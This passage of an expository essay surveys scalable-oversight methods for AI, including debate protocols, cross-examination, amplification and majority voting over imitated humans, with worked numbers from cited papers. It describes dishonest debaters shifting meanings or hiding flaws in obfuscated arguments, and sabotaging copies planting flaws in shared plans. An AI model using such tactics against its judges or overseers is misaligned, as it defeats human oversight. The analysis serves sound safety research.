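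In this version, either team can always find a reply that wins more often than it loses. Its members can both play rock, both play paper, or both play scissors. One of these replies wins, one loses and one ties when the other team's members match, and all three win when they don't. So unless the other team always matches, at least one of the three wins more often than it loses. A team that always matches without communicating must be making the same choice every time, and that has a winning reply too. Both teams can't be ahead at once, so there is no equilibrium. If the two partners on a team shared a secret random number, they could choose at random and still match, which would restore an equilibrium.

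Barnes and colleagues expect this could make training strange or unstable. If a dishonest debater keeps changing the meaning it commits to and the honest one keeps adapting, their strategies may never settle. This concern is about training and doesn't address how well cross-examination works between debaters that are already competent.

### When honest copies disagree

An honest debater's copies may also answer differently, especially if her opponent asks about something obscure. Suppose each copy gives the usual answer to such a question 95% of the time. Among ten copies, there is a 40% chance that at least one gives a different answer, which the opponent can show to the judge. If he tries 20 such questions, he is almost certain to find a contradiction.

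One reply is that a contradiction should count only if it affects the argument. If one copy says "ship" and another says "vessel", a judge should ignore the difference. The judge should also ignore a real disagreement about something the argument doesn't use. An honest copy can also decline to take a position, for example by saying that it isn't sure about an obscure claim. Under the reasoning of Barnes and colleagues, this should hurt a debater only if she later needs that claim.

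A version of cross-examination for human teams offers a better way to detect a debater who changes his meaning to suit the argument. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she challenges him, and his absent partner answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to tell which answer came from Bob. If Bob has been adjusting his answers to escape objections, they should differ from his partner's in a predictable way. If both answers are honest and differ only by chance, Alice's partner can only guess.

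A guess is right half the time, though, so anyone who expected to lose the debate would want to issue a challenge. Repeating the test would help. If Alice's partner had to be right in at least nine out of ten trials, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, while a partner who could spot the difference in 90% of trials would succeed 74% of the time. Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team version when they wrote about it. The team version could also penalize an honest debater who has refined her view during the debate, since her later answers would differ predictably from her partner's.

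Contradictions between imitated humans are weaker evidence of dishonesty. In controversial cases, two honest copies who varied as much as the people in Boerstler and colleagues' study would disagree about 24% of the time. If dishonest copies disagreed half the time, a contradiction would be only about twice as likely from them as from honest copies. A judge would need to know how often the copies disagree on such questions, and can't learn that from one selected exchange.

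### Debate about a human who answers at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 debate protocol lets the human's answers vary. They call it doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less time. If the human always gives the same answer to the same question, debater A writes out every step of the reasoning, debater B points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step.

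If the answers are random, A can cheat by choosing them all, as in the simulation where a transit line breaks down 30 days in a row. The protocol takes this choice away. The task is a program of T steps, some of which ask for a human's judgment, and the debaters work through it one bit at a time:

- A states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given whatever the program reads at that step.
- Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
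- The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
- B can stop the debate and challenge p. The judge then puts the question to humans many times and compares the share of yes answers with p.

Suppose A states 0.75, and the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.43, so the bit is 1. As long as one of the numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, the fractional part of their sum is uniformly random too, so neither debater can influence it alone. A can still cheat by misstating p, but B can challenge that.

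Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long program. If a program asks 100 questions and returns yes only if every answer is yes, lowering each probability of a yes from 1 to 0.99 lowers the chance that the program returns yes from 100% to 37%. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how quickly errors accumulate. Let M be the program, O the stochastic oracle that stands for the human, and O′ any other such oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x:

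|P(M with O returns 1 on x) − P(M with O′ returns 1 on x)| < K × max over z of |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|

Here z ranges over single questions. The program with 100 questions needs a K of at least 63, because an error of 0.01 changed its output by 0.63. A program that asks one question about a randomly chosen study needs a K of about 1. Every program satisfies the condition with a K roughly proportional to T.

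Theorem 6.2 in the 2023 paper covers any yes-or-no problem that a K-Lipschitz program can solve. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments. Running the debate 101 times and taking the majority would raise 60% to about 98%. The theorem's main advantage is that the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the program if K stays constant.

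But a constant number of judgments can still be very large. The protocol sets d to 150K and has the judge ask the disputed question 192d² ln 100 times to check p to within 1/600. This takes about 20 million human judgments when K is 1, and about 2 billion when K is 10. These constants are probably loose, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The number of judgments would still grow with the square of K, so the theorem offers a saving in human judgments only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

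### What the Lipschitz condition leaves out

The Lipschitz condition limits only the effect of errors in the marginals. Its right-hand side compares the oracles one question at a time and has no term for how answers to different questions are related. That term is unnecessary in the paper's model, where every response is independent and the marginals therefore determine the joint distribution, but an imitated human may not fit that model.

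In the earlier example, the human answers 0 to one of questions a and b and 1 to the other. One oracle answers each question with a fair coin toss, and another draws a possible human at the start of each run and answers both questions as that person would. Both oracles give each individual answer a probability of 0.5, so the right-hand side is zero. But a program that checks whether the two answers differ returns yes half the time with the first oracle and always with the second. No value of K could make the right-hand side as large as this difference. The theorem avoids the problem only because its definition of an oracle excludes the second one.

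The judge's test can't distinguish the two oracles either. It estimates the share of yes answers to one disputed question, and that share is about 50% for both oracles if each sample comes from a newly drawn human.

A judge who asks the real Hugh can detect the imitator's error. Hugh's lasting traits are settled, so he always gives 0 to one of the questions, and an imitator that gives 0.5 has made an error in a marginal. The difficulty arises if the judge relies on the imitator instead.

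A program can restore the dependence by writing the answer to a into the question about b. The probability that A states depends on everything the program reads at that step, including the question, so a different answer to a would lead to a different p for b. The protocol doesn't link calls in any other way, so the program's designer has to decide which earlier answers a question should mention.

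### Giving odds on every subclaim

In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to write out the whole argument, which may be impossibly long. A debate that breaks claims down as it goes avoids this, but it lets a dishonest Alice hide her mistake. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

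In the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob gives a joint distribution over which subclaims in each set are true, without having to find the flaw. If he believes that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false but has no idea which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still give a 0% chance that all ten are true. If he had multiplied ten marginals of 0.9, he would have given the number a 35% chance of being prime.

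Alice earns rewards by finding inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities. Suppose he gave a claim a 90% chance in one round. She breaks it into subclaims, and his new joint distribution implies a chance of only 60%. If she has said that 90% was too high, she gains, on average, an amount proportional to the difference of 0.3. She then picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's marginal probability for it. The possible rewards grow with each round, and the last round uses a human judgment instead of Bob's probabilities. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the details that the human judges, so Alice can't adapt them to the argument.

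These checks keep one debater's estimates consistent from round to round. Bob's joint distribution also keeps sibling subclaims consistent, but only the marginal of the chosen subclaim goes on to the next round. The joint distribution also takes a lot of computation. It covers 2^q combinations of answers to q yes-or-no subclaims, and the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and 3 × 10²³ for 26, the number in Christiano and colleagues' sketch of the transit comparison. The method therefore needs trees in which each claim has only a few subclaims.

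For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if this changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Like the Lipschitz condition, this definition limits marginal errors, but the bound has to hold however the errors are correlated.

The difference matters in an example where 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and the claim counts as true if most of the papers support it. Each judgment that a paper supports the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, they overturn the majority about once in 5,000 times. But if they always come in groups of 17, just enough to overturn it, they can do so 39% of the time. A ρ of 4 covers both cases.

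An earlier version of the 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses marginals instead.

For a tree of imitators, stability limits the error rate even if nobody knows the correlations. If each answer at the bottom is wrong with probability at most 1% and ρ is 4, the limit is 4% one level up, then 16% and 64% at the next two levels. To keep the limit near 10% after five levels, the answers at the bottom could be wrong only about once in 10,000 times. Error rates would probably be lower in practice, because these figures assume the worst possible correlations at every level.

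Without stability, an honest Alice may lose even though her argument is correct. An honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments, so the protocol rejects some correct answers but remains safe.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probability estimates with a simpler check. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If an agreed rule doesn't turn those answers into her original claim, she loses at once. Bob then checks whether a few wrong subclaims could overturn the conclusion too easily. If not, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it.

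Bob measures this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If 66 of 99 papers are in favour, at least 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If 50 of 99 are in favour, a single error overturns it, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Alice may continue in the first case and loses in the second.

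Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false and the sensitivity is at most ρ, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the chance that the debate ends on a claim the human can recognise as false is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions are enough to catch a lie 99% of the time. A five-level tree with 99 subclaims per claim would have about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom.

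Here the guarantee holds for each question, while the 2025 protocol works only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does, whereas Bob's winning strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on what Alice does. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can be much more efficient if it can only put questions to the human and the questions at the bottom are all different.

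However, the consistency check can't detect that two subclaims use different conventions. In the transit comparison, Alice could claim that maintaining A costs 300 million and maintaining B costs 176 million. A human who saw either figure alone might accept it. The figures also support her conclusion that B is cheaper, so she could pass every check with a false claim.

The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion. The agreed rule is allowed to reject breakdowns that humans can't easily verify, and it would have to reject this one until Alice stated in both subclaims whether the costs were discounted.

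## What shared randomness does to error correction

Copies that agree on what a question means will still sometimes answer it badly. The simplest protection is to ask several copies and take the majority answer, which works best if the copies fail independently. Suppose each call fails with probability 0.01. A majority of three independent calls fails only if at least two of them fail, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. If all three calls return the result of one shared draw, they succeed or fail together, so the majority fails with probability 0.01, the same as a single call.

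Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let ε be the failure probability of one call, and suppose that the calls share a draw with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. A majority of N calls then fails with probability

E(N) = ρε + (1 − ρ) × (probability that most of N independent calls fail)

If three calls are each wrong 1% of the time and all share a draw 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or about 0.0013. Using five calls reduces this to about 0.00101. No number of calls can bring it below 0.001, because extra votes don't help when all the calls share a draw.

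In this example, ρ is also the correlation between the failures of any two calls. But Anchan and Sen point out that the correlation alone doesn't determine the floor. If each call fails 11% of the time on 9% of questions and never on the rest, the average failure rate is still about 1% and the correlation about 0.1, yet a majority vote over enough calls is almost always right. If calls instead fail slightly more than half the time on 0.4% of questions and 0.8% of the time on the others, the average and the correlation are about the same, but a majority vote over very many calls fails on the whole 0.4%.

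### How often language models fail together

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports correlations mostly between 0.24 and 0.85 for open-weight language models from different families, measured on a somewhat different scale from ρ. If models are each right 80% of the time, correlations in this range would mean that a majority vote among infinitely many of them lowers the error rate from 20% to between 4% and 18%.

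The wrong answers also tend to be the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap, but choosing only strong models might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

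Copies of one imitator share the same weights. Their samples are independent given those weights, but a large vote among them only recovers the imitator's most likely answer. If the imitator mispredicts Hugh's answer, or if Hugh would be wrong about the question, a thousand votes will still return the wrong answer.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano described the problem of combining several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into one that does so more reliably, and called it reliability amplification. He was mainly concerned with copies that stop cooperating altogether, not arithmetic mistakes.

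Amplification makes this problem worse, because one bad copy can spoil the work of the rest. If a team has ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being bad, the team is bad about 10% of the time. The next round builds a team of ten such teams. Even if each original copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, six rounds would raise the failure rate to 63%.

Christiano's proposal starts with three agents, who talk for a while and then each propose an action. They vote on the three proposals, and each may approve as many as it likes. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

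With ε = 0.01, the chance that two or three of the agents are bad is about 0.0003, and Christiano accepts that the group fails in that case. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the bad agent's proposal won a third of those votes, as it would by chance, the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The vote helps only if the good agents can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance. If they let the bad proposal win only one time in ten, the failure rate drops to about 0.3%. Three such groups could act as the three agents in another vote, which would lower the failure rate to about 0.1% if they recognised bad proposals equally well.

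The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A bad agent can cast the deciding vote between the two good agents' proposals, and if it is much cleverer than they are, it can choose the one with a flaw they don't see. Since one of the three agents is bad about 3% of the time, a vote could then be riskier than trusting a single agent. The discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the question.

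Finally, the copies have to fail at random. An argument in a question that would persuade Hugh to sabotage the work will probably persuade all three copies. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, which he hopes to solve by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain such an argument.

Christiano wanted to alternate amplification with voting. Suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and good agents always recognise a bad proposal, so that a vote reduces a failure rate of ε to about 3ε². If the rate starts at 1%, a vote lowers it to 0.03% and amplification raises it to 0.3%. Another vote and another round of amplification bring it to about 0.03%. If it starts at 4%, one vote and one round of amplification bring it to 4.8%, and it keeps growing. If good agents sometimes miss bad proposals and a vote only reduces 1% to 0.3%, each round of amplification needs more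 than one round of voting. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that amplification would add more ability than the voting used up.

### Ninety-nine good answers

Computers can correct errors by repeating a calculation because every correct run gives the same result. Questions for a human, however, often have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't single out the bad answer, which wins 1% of the time however many copies vote.

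A small bias makes this much worse. Suppose the bad answer has a probability of 1.5% and the good ones share the other 98.5% equally, so that each has slightly less than 1%. In a plurality vote, the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority, so with enough voters the bad answer will almost certainly win.

Independent draws prevent the copies from agreeing on a bad answer, but they can also prevent them from agreeing on a good one. A shared draw can solve the second problem. Suppose every copy receives the same description of Hugh, which leads each copy to one particular good answer 90% of the time, some other good answer 9%, and the bad answer 1%. If the procedure replaces any group of three that has no majority, the bad answer wins only about 0.03% of the time.

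### Three good plans

A sequence of decisions raises a similar difficulty. Suppose three copies of Hugh each have a good plan for a city's transport. One wants to extend the trams, another to run more buses, and the third to charge drivers. Each proposes the first step of his own plan, and the tram copy's proposal wins the vote. If the tram copy later fails, the other two can't easily replace him, because they never worked out how his plan should continue.

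Christiano answers that the copies must build a common plan that any of them could carry on. It would also be enough for any two of them to build one, provided the third could judge between them after a failure. Copies who share Hugh's priorities should find this easier than copies with different priorities.

However, copies that share a plan also share any errors in it. If the tram plan relies on an inflated passenger forecast, all three copies use that forecast, and their later votes are no longer independent. A bad agent can also introduce a flaw into the plan while the three discuss it.

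### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

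The MAKER system made separate calls to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call included only the instructions, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, counting two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. It finished the puzzle without a mistake.

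If each call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the error rate that Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers. Without voting, the system would have essentially no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance, and requiring a lead of three would give it about a 99.9% chance.

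These figures assume independent errors. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps were never both wrong on the same step. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected if errors were independent, and discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these cases. One step took 18 votes. In the published samples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same wrong move, but it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which exact matching counted as different answers.

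Every MAKER prompt also contained the same procedure, which moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn and makes the only legal move with another disk on the turns in between. Each step therefore had exactly one right answer. Without this instruction, two copies could have followed different procedures and disagreed about the next move without either making a mistake. MAKER's calls thus share a convention, but their errors are sampled separately. The result is impressive evidence for voting under those conditions, but it provides little evidence of how well voting would work for imitated humans making judgment calls.

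Meyerson and colleagues leave open-ended steps, such as finding a strategy, to future work. In an early experiment on multiplication, some agents proposed ways to split up a problem and others voted on the proposals, so the proposals didn't have to match. With enough votes, this system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The voting resembles Christiano's approval vote, though each multiplication problem still has only one correct answer.

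### Voting over dependent steps

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a general result about chains of n steps in which each step depends on the one before, so that a single error ruins everything after it. They assume that each step has one correct answer and at most A wrong ones. The correct answer must be more likely than every wrong one by at least γ. To keep the chance of any error in the chain below δ, it is enough to take

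m ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(An/δ)

independent samples at each step and use the most common answer. The proof bounds the chance that one particular wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the correct one by exp(−mγ²/2). Adding up this bound over all the wrong answers and all the steps gives the result.

Suppose each call gives the right answer 70% of the time and two wrong answers 20% and 10% of the time, so the gap γ is 0.5. For 1,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, 98 samples per step are enough. For a million steps, 153 are enough, because the number grows only with the logarithm of n. The gap matters much more. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the number for 1,000 steps would rise from 98 to 391.

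Zhao and colleagues also construct a family of cases with two possible answers per step. In these cases, no procedure can do much better if it has to commit to each answer before moving on and never learns whether it was right. A wrong answer leads to questions that look just like those on the correct path, so the procedure can't detect the mistake from later answers.

The 99-to-1 example violates the theorem's assumptions. Each call gives a good answer 99% of the time, but any particular good answer is no more likely than the bad one. If we picked one good answer and called it correct, γ would be zero and the required number of samples would be infinite. Voting works only if a particular good answer is more likely than any bad one, which a high rate of good answers doesn't guarantee.

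The gap also has to hold at every step. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems and measured an average error rate of 4.9% per step, but the rate varied sharply from one state of the calculation to another. Extra votes would make a wrong answer more likely to win in any state where the model was more likely to give that answer than the correct one.

A reliable checker avoids much of this. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each call is right 75% of the time, and the same 1% limit on failure applies. Voting between two possible answers takes 93 calls per step, while having a perfect checker examine every answer takes about 1.3. In the 99-to-1 example, a checker that recognised all the good answers could accept any of them. But a checker that imitates the same Hugh may miss his mistakes. In Anchan and Sen's model, a checker that would normally catch 90% of errors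 catches only 45% if it shares the cause of the error half the time.

### Sharing traits and keeping errors fresh

An obvious compromise is for the copies to share the traits and conventions that lead them to the same good answer, but to draw momentary errors separately for each call. Sampling from a fixed person does this, whereas a fixed answer function would make every repeated vote the same.

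The compromise is harder when an error comes from a trait. Suppose that 0.2% of the Hughs the AI considers possible would sabotage every answer, while the others fail on 0.8% of questions through momentary slips. A single call then fails about 1% of the time. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong result.

| Sampling | One question, three votes | 1,000 questions, three votes each | 1,000 questions, seven votes each |
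|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.03% | 26% | 0.03% |
| Fixed person | 0.22% | 18% | 0.21% |
| Fixed answer function from one person | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

On one question, independent draws do better than a fixed person because good Hughs can outvote a lone saboteur. Over 1,000 questions with three votes each, the fixed person does slightly better because the AI risks drawing a saboteur only once. With seven votes, slips hardly matter and independent draws do better again. In the table, a run with one wrong result counts the same as a run in which a saboteur got all 1,000 wrong.

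The AI could share only some of Hugh's traits. Let c stand for his conventions and priorities, and d for his other traits, including any tendency to sabotage. The AI draws c once for the whole tree, and each call draws its own d from the traits that are plausible given c:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ_c P(c) × s(y₁ | x₁, c) × … × s(yₙ | xₙ, c), where s(y | x, c) = Σ_d P(d | c) p(y | x, c, d)

Each answer keeps its original marginal distribution. The copies share their conventions, and they can still outvote an occasional saboteur.

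Some traits could be put in c or drawn separately for each copy, and someone has to decide which. Suppose Hugh may or may not trust contractors' estimates. When several copies vote on what design A will cost, the AI should draw this trait separately, so that a careful majority can outvote a gullible copy. When one copy prices design A and another prices design B, the trait should go in c, so that both treat the estimates the same way and the comparison is fair. The right choice therefore depends on how the procedure uses the answers. It may also depend on whether the estimates are too low, which could be what the user wants to find out.

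Even a careful division may not separate the two kinds of trait completely, because c is evidence about d. A Hugh who ignores official forecasts may also be more likely to ignore instructions. But the separation doesn't have to be perfect. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that for questions with one right answer, shared causes of error limit what voting can achieve only if they can make voters wrong more often than right. If the shared traits make each copy wrong 20% of the time, a majority of 21 copies is wrong about 0.1% of the time, but if they make each copy wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 83% of the time.

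So the copies can share a trait that causes some errors, as long as it doesn't make them usually wrong. A user could test a sampled description of Hugh on questions with known answers and reject it if the copies were usually wrong. This test would be less informative about the questions people most want a tree of Hughs to answer, because nobody knows their answers.

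## How much contradiction harms decomposed reasoning

If two copies of Hugh disagree about how many stops a tram line has, at least one of them has miscounted. If one lists the stops from north to south and the other from south to north, both lists are right, but a timetable that combines them won't work. If they disagree about how much a poor passenger's time matters compared with a rich one's, neither has made an obvious mistake, and the tree may recommend a plan that neither of them would choose.

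Many subquestions mix questions of fact, convention and value. In Christiano and colleagues' sketch of the transit comparison, the trade-off between immediate and distant costs splits into estimating interest rates, estimating what the money would earn elsewhere, and evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences". The first two are mainly questions of fact, and the last is a question of value. Whether to report maintenance as a yearly cost or a 30-year total is a question of convention.

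### When one answer is correct

Suppose each copy counts the stops correctly 95% of the time, and wrong counts rarely match. Two copies then disagree about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), and the parent knows to ask again. A parent that asked only once would use a wrong count 5% of the time without warning. Contradictions about facts are therefore useful if somebody notices them. With a fixed answer function, both calls would return the same wrong count, so asking twice would not reveal the error.

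The parent may not see the contradiction if the two counts go to different branches. One branch might use 40 stops to estimate construction costs while another uses 42 to estimate travel times. But the underlying problem is the miscount, which would remain even if both branches used the same wrong number.

### A program in two halves

Now suppose a parent call has to write a program that calculates how many minutes a trip takes. It has one call write a function that reads a time such as "9:30", and another write a function that uses the first one to compute the trip's length.

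```python
# First call
def read_time(text):
    hours, minutes = text.split(":")
    return 60 * int(hours) + int(minutes)

# Second call
def trip_minutes(start, end):
    return 60 * (read_time(end) - read_time(start))
```

The first copy returns the time in minutes after midnight, so "9:30" becomes 570. The second copy treats the times as hours, with "9:30" as 9.5, and multiplies their difference by 60 to get minutes. For a trip from 9:30 to 10:15, the program returns 60 × (615 − 570) = 2,700 minutes instead of 45.

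| First half returns | Second half expects | Result for 9:30 to 10:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Minutes | 45 |
| Hours | Hours | 45 |
| Minutes | Hours | 2,700 |
| Hours | Minutes | 0.75 |

Each half is correct under its own convention, so testing it alone would not reveal the mismatch. If each copy independently chooses minutes 90% of the time, the halves are incompatible 18% of the time. Taking a majority of three calls for each half would reduce this to about 5%. If the copies chose minutes and hours equally often, voting on each half separately would leave the failure rate at 50%. In either case, choosing the unit once and using it for both halves would prevent the problem, as would including the words "in minutes after midnight" in both questions.

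The harm from the mismatch depends on what the tree is used for. If it only has to find the fastest of several trips, it will still pick the right one, because the program overstates every trip's time by the same factor of 60.

The 2018 amplification experiments also contained questions with several correct answers. To find the distance between two points in a network, the hand-written program asked for the first point on a shortest path. If there were several shortest paths, different first points could be correct. The program checked that the answer was a neighbour of the starting point, then asked for the distance from that neighbour to the destination and added one. It avoided a conflict by naming the chosen point in the next question.

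### Different weights in different branches

For a question of value, suppose three transit designs save passengers the following numbers of hours each week, in thousands.

| Design | Hours saved in poor districts | Hours saved elsewhere | Total if all hours count equally | Total if hours in poor districts count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 18 |

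A copy who counts all hours equally ranks A first, B second and C last. A copy who triples the hours in poor districts reverses that order. No single weight would put B first.

Counting all hours equally ranks A first, B second and C third, and tripling the hours in poor districts reverses that order. One call compares A with C, and another compares the winner with B. If the two copies use different weights, B wins, because the second copy ranks the first copy's choice last. This happens 42% of the time if each copy independently counts all hours equally with probability 0.7 and otherwise triples the hours in poor districts. If both copies share one draw, B never wins, and the tree picks A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time.

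The user wants the copies to use the weight that Hugh would endorse. Giving every copy the same arbitrary weight to use would easily make them agree, but it could produce a consistent answer that he rejects. The program did not have this problem, because minutes and hours would have worked equally well.

Disagreement about values does less harm if the parent averages many opinions. If many copies scored every design and the parent averaged their scores, hours in poor districts would count about 1.6 times as much as other hours, and C would win narrowly. This is a reasonable compromise for someone unsure how much weight Hugh would give poor districts.

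### Ought's experiments with people

As of July, Ought (2018) had tried decomposed reasoning only informally, with one person doing all the steps. It planned to find out how much harder the work becomes when different people do the steps in isolation.

By December, Ought (2018) had run seven one-hour sessions with its Mosaic app, each with 7 to 10 participants. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and they usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so participants finished only a few of them. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also found that they needed shared norms, such as whether to return unused time or spend it all. By the end of the year, participants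 had proposed some norms but didn't follow them consistently.

In the Relay experiments, participants took turns at programming puzzles, working for ten minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Some puzzles got fewer than five turns, some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles even working alone, and earlier participants sometimes left bugs. Ought described both sets of experiments as exploratory and did not report how many failures were due to incompatible choices.

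Ought reused stored answers in a separate prototype, Affable. A person worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for describing computations, and the stored steps were then enough to evaluate every other expression. This is a favourable case because evaluation follows fixed rules and requires no judgment. The Mosaic and Relay apps had no such automation, so these experiments can't show whether reusing answers makes people's judgments more consistent.

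Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a change from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. In the resulting experiment (Ought, 2020), one expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotes. Another expert added quotes against it. Participants who hadn't read the review then judged single steps of the argument, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

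The analysis covered 49 of these arguments, with 207 steps and 1,552 judgments. Ought chose the passing standard afterwards to keep false acceptances rare. With that standard, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Three other standards gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The results depended on the standard because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

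Most of the errors that Ought examined look like ordinary mistakes. Under one standard, the method accepted nine false claims. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight cases, individual steps were too complex in eight, and ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three (a case could have several causes). One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotes from a review that called them "kids" and "brats". One judge could take "kids" to mean teenagers and another could take it to mean immature adults without either misreading the quote. The rest of the review, which the judges couldn't see, showed that the activists were adults.

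The judges were also different people. Copies of one person would probably disagree less, so the spread in these judgments is a poor estimate of how often imitated Hughs would contradict each other.

### Passing on earlier summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into short sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

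Along with its own text, each call received the earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, in order, as far as they would fit. When the model summarised the twelfth section, it could use the names and events in its summaries of the first eleven. This resembles reading in one sitting, except that the model sees only summaries of what it has read. Wu and colleagues did this because later passages may make little sense on their own, and because they wanted each summary to follow naturally from the last. In an early test, the extra context improved the model's predictions of human-written summaries, but the test didn't measure how often the summaries contradicted each other.

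The final evaluation used 40 popular books from 2020. Human raters gave over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual tasks, because errors accumulate up the tree.

Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Passing that summary to later calls could make them agree with the mistake. Chapter summaries might also leave out details that are each too small to include but together show a growing resentment between two characters. Making the calls consistent with each other wouldn't bring those details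 back.

Ought's later programming tutorial, *Amplification Revisited*, makes a related change. It switches from asking subquestions in parallel to asking them in sequence, so that later ones can depend on earlier answers.

### Two coding agents in one program

Recent experiments with coding agents come closer to isolating the harm from incompatible choices. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in the same program and tested whether the combined code completed both tasks. They prepared 155 task pairs of two types.

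- In a complementary pair, the two pieces have to share an interface. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, which stores values under names.
- In a contradictory pair, both agents have to change the same code, and the obvious changes clash. For example, two new options might compete for the same position in a command. A solution that satisfies both requirements exists, but neither agent knows about the other's requirement.

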